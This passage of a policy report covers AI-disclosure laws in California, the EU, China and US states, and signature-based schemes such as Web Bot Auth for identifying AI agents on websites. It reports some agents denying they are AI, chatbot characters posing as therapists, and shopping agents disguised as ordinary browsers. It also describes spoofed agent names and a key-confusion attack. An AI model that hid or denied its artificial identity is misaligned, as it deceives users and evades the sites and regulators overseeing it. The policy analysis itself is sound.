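A credential can be useful long before most people have one if a platform lets flagged visitors use it to clear the flag. In the earlier example with a million visits, 1% of them by agents, the detector flags 19,800 people and 9,500 agents. If 30% of the people and 5% of the agents can show a credential, the platform clears 5,940 people and 475 agents. This is worthwhile unless a missed agent is more than 12 times as bad as a wrongful block. When agents make 30% of visits, the same policy clears 4,200 people and 14,250 agents, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful block is at least 3.4 times as bad as a missed agent.

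## Laws that require AI to disclose itself

California, the European Union, China and a growing number of other US states require some AI systems, or their output, to carry a notice that they are artificial. Companies that openly sell chatbots can comply easily. But operators who profit from passing their AI off as human have an incentive not to disclose it, and finding them requires detection methods that also mistake some people for AI.

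### The rules in force

California's 2019 bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is narrow. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot does not violate it. The Zurich researchers' accounts on Change My View sold nothing and sought no votes, so a law like this would probably not have covered them. It also wouldn't cover an agent that fills in surveys. According to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), a "bot" is an account on which all or substantially all of the activity is automated, which leaves out many accounts that a person and a program run together. The law also exempts platforms. A bill to amend it passed the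 Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee shelved it that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers far more, because it requires no intent to deceive. Providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to AI agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or negotiate. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, much as the AI assistant that phoned a South Korean recruiter about a job interview did. A notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". Customer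 service staff who use AI to draft replies don't have to disclose this if they properly review the replies and send them themselves.

Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Professional users of AI must visibly label deepfakes. They must do the same for AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.

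The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed several parts of the AI Act. Within Article 50, it delayed only the requirement for machine-readable marks, and only for systems on the market before 2 August. That delay ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so all of Article 50 now applies.

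Most of the newer US laws deal with chatbots that people knowingly use. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 laws that 15 states had enacted by late August. Fourteen of them require chatbots to tell every user that they aren't human, and half of those require a reminder every three hours. Washington's law covers AI companions that form a "sustained human-like relationship" with the user, but not chatbots used only for customer service, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). A reminder may help someone who is becoming attached to a companion, but few users of these products will have mistaken them for people. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns companies that the companion laws expose them to statutory damages and possible class actions.

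China's rules apply to content, and they give platforms a large part of the work. An English translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) sets out what a platform must do with each post:

1. If the file contains a hidden label showing that AI generated it, the platform adds a visible notice.
2. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform adds a notice that it might be.
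3. If there is neither, but the platform detects signs of AI, it adds a notice that the content is *suspected* of being AI-generated.

The third step makes a detector part of the disclosure law, so a false alarm puts an AI label on a person's work.

| Duty | Applies from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California: no deceptive bots in sales or elections | 1 July 2019 | None stated in section 17941 |
| China: visible and hidden labels on AI content | 1 September 2025 | Set by other laws and regulations |
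| California: companion chatbots disclose that they aren't human | 1 January 2026 | Statutory damages |
| EU: tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU: label deepfakes and some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 | The same |
| EU: machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | The same |
| Oregon and Washington: companion chatbots disclose that they aren't human | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |

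The last date comes from Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The EU's maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

### What "obvious" can mean

Article 50(1) doesn't require providers to give notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. The experiments described earlier suggest that this is rarely obvious from a conversation alone, since even ELIZA fooled some judges.

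The Commission accepts that recognising AI is getting harder and limits the exemption to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt left". It isn't enough for that person to know that chatbots exist. Providers also can't rely on the exemption if the audience includes children, elderly people or others to whom the AI would be less obvious.

The Commission's examples of obvious AI include coding assistants available only to professional developers, in-house tools for trained staff, and characters in single-player video games. In each case, people know from the setting that they are dealing with an AI, whatever it writes. A helpdesk chatbot on a public website doesn't count as obvious. The guidelines also mention clues such as a robotic voice, but a developer can replace the voice, whereas a single-player game will have only one human player however good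 the models get.

A company that wanted to show by experiment that its AI is obviously an AI would need to measure both error rates. If "almost no doubt" meant catching 95% of AIs while mistaking only 5% of people for AIs, the audience would need a d-prime of 3.3. The people in Yan's group chats had a d-prime of about 0.12.

A failed Illinois bill used the reverse wording. It would have required a notice whenever a chatbot or agent might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it was human, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). When people's accuracy in telling AI from humans is close to chance, both wordings would generally require operators to disclose AI in ordinary text chat.

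### What a missing label tells the reader

Suppose a share $p$ of accounts are AI, a share $c$ of those comply with a disclosure law, and no person's account carries a label. The unlabelled accounts then consist of $p(1-c)$ silent AIs and $1-p$ people, so the probability that an unlabelled account is AI is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + 1 - p}$$

| Share of accounts that are AI | 50% comply | 80% comply | 95% comply |
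|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 2.1% |

If 30% of accounts are AI and 80% of those comply, a missing label lowers the chance that an account is AI from 30% to 7.9%. However, the AI accounts that don't comply are not a random sample. A romance scammer has far more to lose by disclosing an AI agent than a bank has by disclosing a chatbot. Even the Zurich researchers, who weren't committing fraud, said disclosure would have made their study unfeasible. If the 80% who comply would have caused only 5% of the harm, the law leaves at least 95% of it in place.

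Compliance will also vary from one place to another. On a dating site where 30% of the accounts were AI and only a tenth of those disclosed it, an unlabelled account would still have a 28% chance of being AI. A user who had learned to trust unlabelled accounts elsewhere would be misled there. Labels on harmless chatbots therefore help undisclosed agents, because they make users more likely to assume that unlabelled accounts are human.

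Unlabelled accounts deserve some extra trust, but experiments on posts and images suggest that people give them too much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect" in earlier research. When only some items carried a credibility warning, people found the others more credible, even after researchers had explained how the labelling worked.

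Labels about AI can have a similar effect. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them. But it also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. The labels were correct about where the images came from, but people wrongly treated them as a guide to whether the claims were true. Nobody in these experiments was talking to an unlabelled stranger, so the size of the effect in conversation is uncertain.

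### Whether people believe disclosures, and what they cost

People tend to believe labels when they see them. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) compares ten label designs, all of which led participants to think that the content was AI-generated or edited, although participants trusted some designs more than others. Ordinary users may not notice labels at all, since they probably pay less attention when scrolling through a feed than participants do in an experiment. The Commission also warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a label they see everywhere.

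People who disclose using AI usually lose some trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, that found this effect whether or not participants already suspected AI use. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), AI labels made articles about a policy seem less accurate and reduced readers' interest in the policy, but had no statistically significant effect on support for it. This fits the earlier finding that messages persuade people about equally well with or without an AI label.

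The loss of trust gives even honest operators a reason not to disclose AI use. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that AI alterations to posts had no significant effect on trust when readers weren't told about them. *Unspectacular Feed* mentions research on news in which detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more often but reduced trust and subscriptions, even though the same readers said they preferred detail. A publisher that discloses fully may lose customers to one that doesn't. This evidence concerns trust and buying more than cooperation, and a chatbot that works with someone for weeks might recover what it lost by being labeled as AI.

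In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* also describes, participants read Airbnb profiles that people had written, some of them presented as AI-written. The AI label lowered trust, but only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles. A disclosure law creates that mixture. Because people had written all the profiles, the experiment also measures the trust someone would lose if a platform wrongly labelled their profile as AI.

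### Asking an AI what it is

The Commission's guidelines require providers to ensure that a system discloses that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. Whether a model does so depends heavily on its instructions. In the survey experiments, some agents nearly always admitted using AI, while most of those instructed to protect a human identity rarely did.

Role-playing makes honesty harder to define. Some characters on the chatbot platform Character.AI present themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A user might reasonably ask such a character whether it is real, and an answer that stays in character would be a lie.

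The formula for a missing label also applies when the other party denies being an AI, with $c$ as the share of AIs that would admit it. Suppose 30% of the parties someone might be talking to are AIs. If 97% of AIs would admit it, a "no" leaves a 1.3% chance that the other party is an AI. If only 8% would, the chance is still 28%. For the same reason, a "no" from Jessica Lindsey, the call-centre worker, can't reassure a caller who thinks that machines lie. A "yes" is much stronger evidence, since people rarely claim to be machines.

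### Enforcement, and who gets flagged

Regulators can enforce disclosure by inspecting products. They already know that a chatbot on sale is an AI, so they can't mistake a person for one. An inspector can open the chatbot, check for the notice, ask it whether it is human, and see whether a customer can instruct it to lie. In April 2026, China's internet regulator penalised the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for failing to label AI content properly, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that the measures included inquiries, orders to fix the problem and warnings, and that the authorities also punished the individuals responsible.

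Policing accounts and posts requires someone to first work out which ones are AI. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports a campaign that penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) reports that by the following month, six large Chinese platforms had removed over 37,000 videos, suspended over 3,400 accounts and added labels to more than 600,000 videos. Those labels also covered invented dramas and staged marketing. These counts show that China enforces its rules on a large scale, but they don't measure how many of the flagged people had used no AI.

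AI detectors have wrongly flagged some people. OECD's *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work* (2026) summarises reports that Chinese detectors classified human-written papers and personal media as AI-generated. Students faced academic penalties, other people lost access to digital services, and some writers made their work less natural to get past the software. People wrongly flagged on social platforms can also lose their audience. China Daily (2025) quotes a platform whose system labels undeclared AI posts, ranks them lower, and may hide them or suspend the account.

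As more AIs comply with a disclosure law, a larger share of the accounts flagged as undisclosed AIs belong to people. On a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, 30% of them AI, the example test catches 95% of AIs and wrongly flags 2% of people. Without a disclosure law, its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are AIs, is 95%. If 80% of the AIs label themselves, 60,000 unlabeled ones remain. The test flags 57,000 of them and the same 14,000 people as before, so precision falls to 80%. If the unlabeled AIs are also better disguised and the test catches only half of them, precision is 68%. On a platform where AIs are 1% of accounts, 80% compliance reduces precision from 32% to 9%, even if the test still catches 95% of the unlabeled AIs.

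Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of Article 50 can complain to the authorities, but public complaints won't solve this problem because people often mistake humans for AI. When Yan's participants called a teammate AI, they were wrong slightly more than half the time. National authorities handle most enforcement in the EU, and the duties are only four months old, so there is little evidence to judge them by yet.

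US states have mostly relied on older laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that attorneys general are applying laws on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising to AI products. In October 2026, 40 of them intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy to protect children and keep users' conversations private, after an investigation into possible consumer protection and privacy violations.

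### The case for a rule that is hard to enforce

A disclosure law can still change what companies do by default. According to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at China's internet regulator, argues that labelling turns questions about what AI made, and who made it, into workable, traceable rules. Many operators don't mean to deceive anyone and will leave a notice in place if their software comes with one. That prevents their agents from being mistaken for humans by accident, and users learn to expect a notice from any reputable business.

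Fines give operators a reason to comply if the authorities can identify them. A company is better off disclosing when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the fine, exceeds what it gains from silence. A firm with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum EU fine of €300 million, so a 1% chance of that fine costs it €3 million on average. For a small firm with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum is €60,000, and the same 1% chance costs €600 on average. An anonymous scammer abroad can ignore the fine almost entirely. The law therefore puts the most pressure on large companies, which also have the most customers.

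Authorities also don't need a detector to catch such a company. An employee may report it, a customer may save the conversation, or investigators may find a written instruction never to admit to being an AI. In California, that instruction would help prove the intent to mislead that the bot law requires. Under Article 50(1), the authority wouldn't have to prove intent, only that the provider's system interacted with people without disclosing that it was an AI, and that this wasn't already obvious.

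## Schemes that identify AI agents

A disclosure notice tells a person that they are dealing with an AI, but a website's software needs identification that it can check automatically, such as a cryptographic signature from the agent's operator. Signatures make it very hard for one agent to pass as another, but they don't reveal an agent that doesn't sign.

### A name that anyone can copy

A request for a webpage normally includes a line of text called the User-Agent, which names the visitor's browser or bot. An honest operator puts its agent's name there, but anyone can copy that name, so sites often also check whether the request comes from an internet address that the operator uses. Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that this puts small operators at a disadvantage. Those who rent servers lose their reputation when their address changes, and can end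 up on a block list because of something a stranger did from the same address.

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how attackers exploited a copied name, using figures from Cequence, a company that sells bot defence. In one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page, where attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords, and all returned errors.

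That was about 1.5 times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. If one site had received both groups and trusted the name each visitor claimed, three in five of the visits it accepted as coming from agents would have been attacks. A single operation produced all the false visits, so this rate isn't typical, but it shows how easily one attacker can outnumber the real agents.

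### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth adds a signature that other operators can't copy onto their own requests. Meunier and Major (2026), who work for Cloudflare and Google, set out the method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*:

1. The operator creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a fixed location on its own web domain.
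2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a few facts. These include at least the name of the site it is visiting, the address where the operator publishes its keys, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the keys.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address and keeps a copy for later visits.
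5. The site uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone signed with a different private key or changed any of the signed facts.

Because the signature covers the site's name, a dishonest site can't reuse a signature it receives to impersonate the agent on other sites. But anyone who intercepts a request may be able to reuse its signature on the same site until it expires, and if the agent signed only the minimum, they can use it to request any page there. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours and that agents also sign details such as the page requested.

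A valid signature proves only that whoever sent the request, or first signed it, held a key published at that address. It doesn't show that the operator is honest or that the site should allow the visit. Reyzelman (2026) likewise argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing who a visitor is doesn't settle whether to let them in. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again under another, which the protocol isn't designed to prevent.

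### Agent IDs and proof of permission

Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that operators publish a machine-readable card giving an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The card is less specific than the ID that Chan and colleagues proposed for each running instance, because one card can cover a service with millions of users.

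If one of the users sharing an agent misbehaves and a site can see only the agent, the site must either tolerate that user or block everyone who shares the agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this loss of visibility. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one account behind a shared agent.

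Authenticated delegation would add proof that a customer asked the agent to act, which none of the methods above provides. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) recommends that public services and businesses use a scheme in which a person gives their agent a permission stating what it may do, how much it may spend and until when. The service checks the operator's signature, then checks that the permission covers the exact action and hasn't expired or been cancelled. It also applies its own limits, such as a spending cap, and asks the person to confirm anything unusual or irreversible. Afterwards it sends the person a receipt so they can challenge what the agent did.

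The confirmation matters because a criminal who hijacks an agent may also get a valid permission. World's AgentKit shows only that a real person is behind an agent, not that the person agreed to a particular purchase.

Web Bot Auth doesn't cover delegation. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent uses a browser that another company runs remotely, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. A site can verify both signatures, but they don't show that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it.

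The standards are unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on signing. According to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group aimed to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but in September the signing protocol was still a draft. Work on delegation is at an earlier stage. In April, a W3C community group discussed MCPI, a proposed framework for agent identity and delegation, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). In July, speakers at IETF (2026) sessions on OAuth, a standard for giving apps access to accounts, were analysing what it lacks for agents. By November a new coalition was taking agent identity to the IETF, but Rijo reports that its members were unnamed.

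### False names, rejected agents and silent agents

A site that relies on identification can accept a false name, reject a genuine agent, or mistake an unidentified agent for a person.

Signatures nearly eliminate false names, provided that the real agent signs and the site stops trusting the name alone. The attackers at the marketplace would have needed the real operator's private key. If someone steals a key, the operator can remove the public half from its domain, but sites that have stored a copy may keep accepting it until they refresh it. An attacker can also fool a careless site without stealing a key. The attacker publishes a key on their own domain and visits the site, which stores the key. They then sign a second request with the same key but give a famous company's address. If the site looks up the key without checking which address it came from, it will attribute the request to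 the company.

Signatures also create new ways to reject a genuine agent. A proxy between the agent and the site may rewrite part of the signed request, which makes the check fail. If the server that holds an operator's keys goes down, sites without a stored copy can't verify any of that operator's agents. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat a signature they can't check as "unverified" instead of false, and to judge the visitor with the methods they already use. They give no figures for how often these failures happen.

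Signatures identify only the agents that use them. For example, in September 2026, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, Cequence found a new stream of automated traffic on the websites of a large telecom carrier. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. It signed in to accounts, passed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

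A browser update revealed the agent. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but about 98% of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours, as would happen if one company updated all its browsers at once. Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic was allowed to continue. This evidence came from comparing thousands of visits, so it would have been little help in judging the first one. Behavioural traces like those Kang and colleagues studied can identify an agent from a single visit, but the IETF group's charter excludes methods of distinguishing people from bots that do not identify themselves.

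### Why an agent might stay silent

An operator gains access by signing only if sites admit its signed agent more often than they fail to detect an unsigned one. The products in Roundtable's benchmark caught between 33% and 87% of bots. If they did equally well on a particular unsigned agent, and sites blocked it whenever they detected it, the agent would get into 67% of sites that used the weakest product and 13% of those that used the strongest. Signing would therefore increase access only if more than 67% of the first group, or more than 13% of the second, admitted the signed agent. Better detection can thus encourage operators to identify their agents, even though many people present detection and identification as alternatives.

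A presentation on reCAPTCHA at an IETF meeting described agents as "guilty by association" with abusive automation, and argued that they will need special treatment to succeed. Amazon's terms instead restrict AI agents to the public parts of its website and require them to identify themselves, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon can easily enforce the restriction against agents that identify themselves. Modern Retail (November 2025) reported a new Amazon rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name that ChatGPT's agent gives when it fetches live information.

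Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user, refused to give the assistant a name that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California computer misuse laws, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts.

On 4 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order. It reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the customers who use it, not Perplexity, access Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The digital rights group EFF had argued for this reading and welcomed the decision. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

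The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in those laws and to the facts before it, so the ruling doesn't give agents a general right not to identify themselves. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

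The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new personal agent from Meta. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Meta had already declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, so identification alone would probably not have satisfied Amazon.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which identify themselves to restaurants and accept each restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports Perplexity's argument that an agent inherits its user's permissions. Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports its claim that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. If that claim is even partly right, an honest and well-behaved agent still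 costs Amazon money, so its operator has reason to expect a block however good the agent's signature is.

### Do people get fewer false alarms?

If willing agents identify themselves, a site has fewer left to find. But, as with disclosure labels, its test still flags as many people as before unless the site raises the threshold.

How far it should raise the threshold depends on the harm that the remaining agents do. Let $N_p$ be the number of people, $N_a$ the number of unsigned agents, and $L$ how many times more common a given score is among those agents than among people. With $C_f$ and $C_m$ again as the costs of a false alarm and a missed agent, flagging everyone who has that score does less harm than passing them if

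$$L > \frac{N_p\,C_f}{N_a\,C_m}$$

The denominator is the total harm that the unsigned agents would do if the site missed all of them. If harmless agents start to sign, the number of unsigned agents, $N_a$, falls, but their average harm, $C_m$, rises in proportion. The total stays the same, so the best threshold does too.

The table applies this to the earlier example of a site with a million visits, 30% of them by agents, where the test wrongly flags 14,000 people. It assumes that the test's original threshold was the best one before any agents signed, that 80% of agents now sign, and that the site no longer tests those that do.

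| Share of all agent harm that the signers would have done | People wrongly flagged at the new best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14,000 |
| 5% | 13,500 |
| 50% | 8,800 |
| 80% | 4,500 |

Many of the agents that would sign may be near the top of the table. In Cequence's sample of 281,627 agent visits from mid-October, 85% only read pages or compared products. About one in seven booked, bought, signed in or managed an account. A shop that worries about stolen accounts would lose little by missing an agent that compares prices, so identifying such agents would hardly change the shop's best threshold. But a publisher that depends on advertising may count reading itself as harm. If most reading agents signed, the publisher could be much more lenient with all other visitors.

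The agents that don't sign may also be harder to recognise. Cequence says that its behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of that traffic scored too low for conventional bot detection to flag. Pogorelec's article gives no false-alarm rate for Cequence's analysis.

Signatures can also reduce the number of people blocked by mistake. A site that blocks a misbehaving bot by its internet address also blocks everyone else using that address, and Nottingham notes that people wrongly blocked have little recourse. If the bot signs its requests, the site can restrict only that bot. It is uncertain how many people this could help, but wrongful blocking may be common. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems erred on 7–15% of real traffic.

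Sites may mistakenly begin to treat a missing signature as suspicious. Meunier and Major state that the absence of a signature gives no information about the visitor. If anything, it is slight evidence that the visitor is human, since some agents sign their requests and ordinary people don't.

### Gatekeepers and privacy

Anyone with a web domain can publish a key, but a site still has to decide which operators to trust, and most sites will probably leave that to a large company. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* says that an agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy before the company will classify it as a "signed agent". Agent Community, which criticises this arrangement, says that operators have to apply, generate enough traffic to qualify, and may lose their listing if their traffic dwindles. Sites could therefore treat a new or small agent as an unknown bot even if its signature is valid.

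Such objections disrupted the IETF group's work. At a November 2025 meeting, so many participants questioned what problem the group was solving that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Daniel Gillmor described a bot that Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, might use to check what price an anonymous shopper sees. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it a different price. Gillmor also warned that if detectors and disguised bots keep competing despite such schemes, the schemes may mainly give faster access to operators with plenty of money. Alissa Cooper objected that identity is a poor proxy for good behaviour, which is also the argument for judging conduct instead.

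Signatures threaten privacy most when an agent serves one person. If someone runs an agent from their own domain, every site it visits sees the same address, and the sites could combine their records to track that person. Meunier and Major therefore advise tying keys to a company or role rather than an individual. This protects customers of a large service better than people who run their own agents. Giving each user of a shared agent an ID could allow the same tracking, unless the ID differed from site to site.

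In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose that an organisation called an anchor vet operators, for instance by checking that they are registered companies, and issue each a credential. The agent then uses a zero-knowledge proof, like those in personhood credentials, to show a site that the anchor has approved it without revealing which agent it is. The site can still limit how many requests each agent makes. In July 2026 the IETF working group scheduled 40 minutes for this design and 40 minutes for Web Bot Auth (IETF, 2026).

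A site using the anonymous design couldn't charge Consumer Reports' bot a special price, because it couldn't tell that bot apart from the others the anchor had approved. For the same reason, it couldn't block a single bad agent or audit what that agent had done. If the anchor's checks were cheap and easy to pass, an operator could also collect several credentials and multiply its allowance. Rescorla and Barnes accept these limits in exchange for anonymity, and caution that their design hasn't yet had much security analysis.
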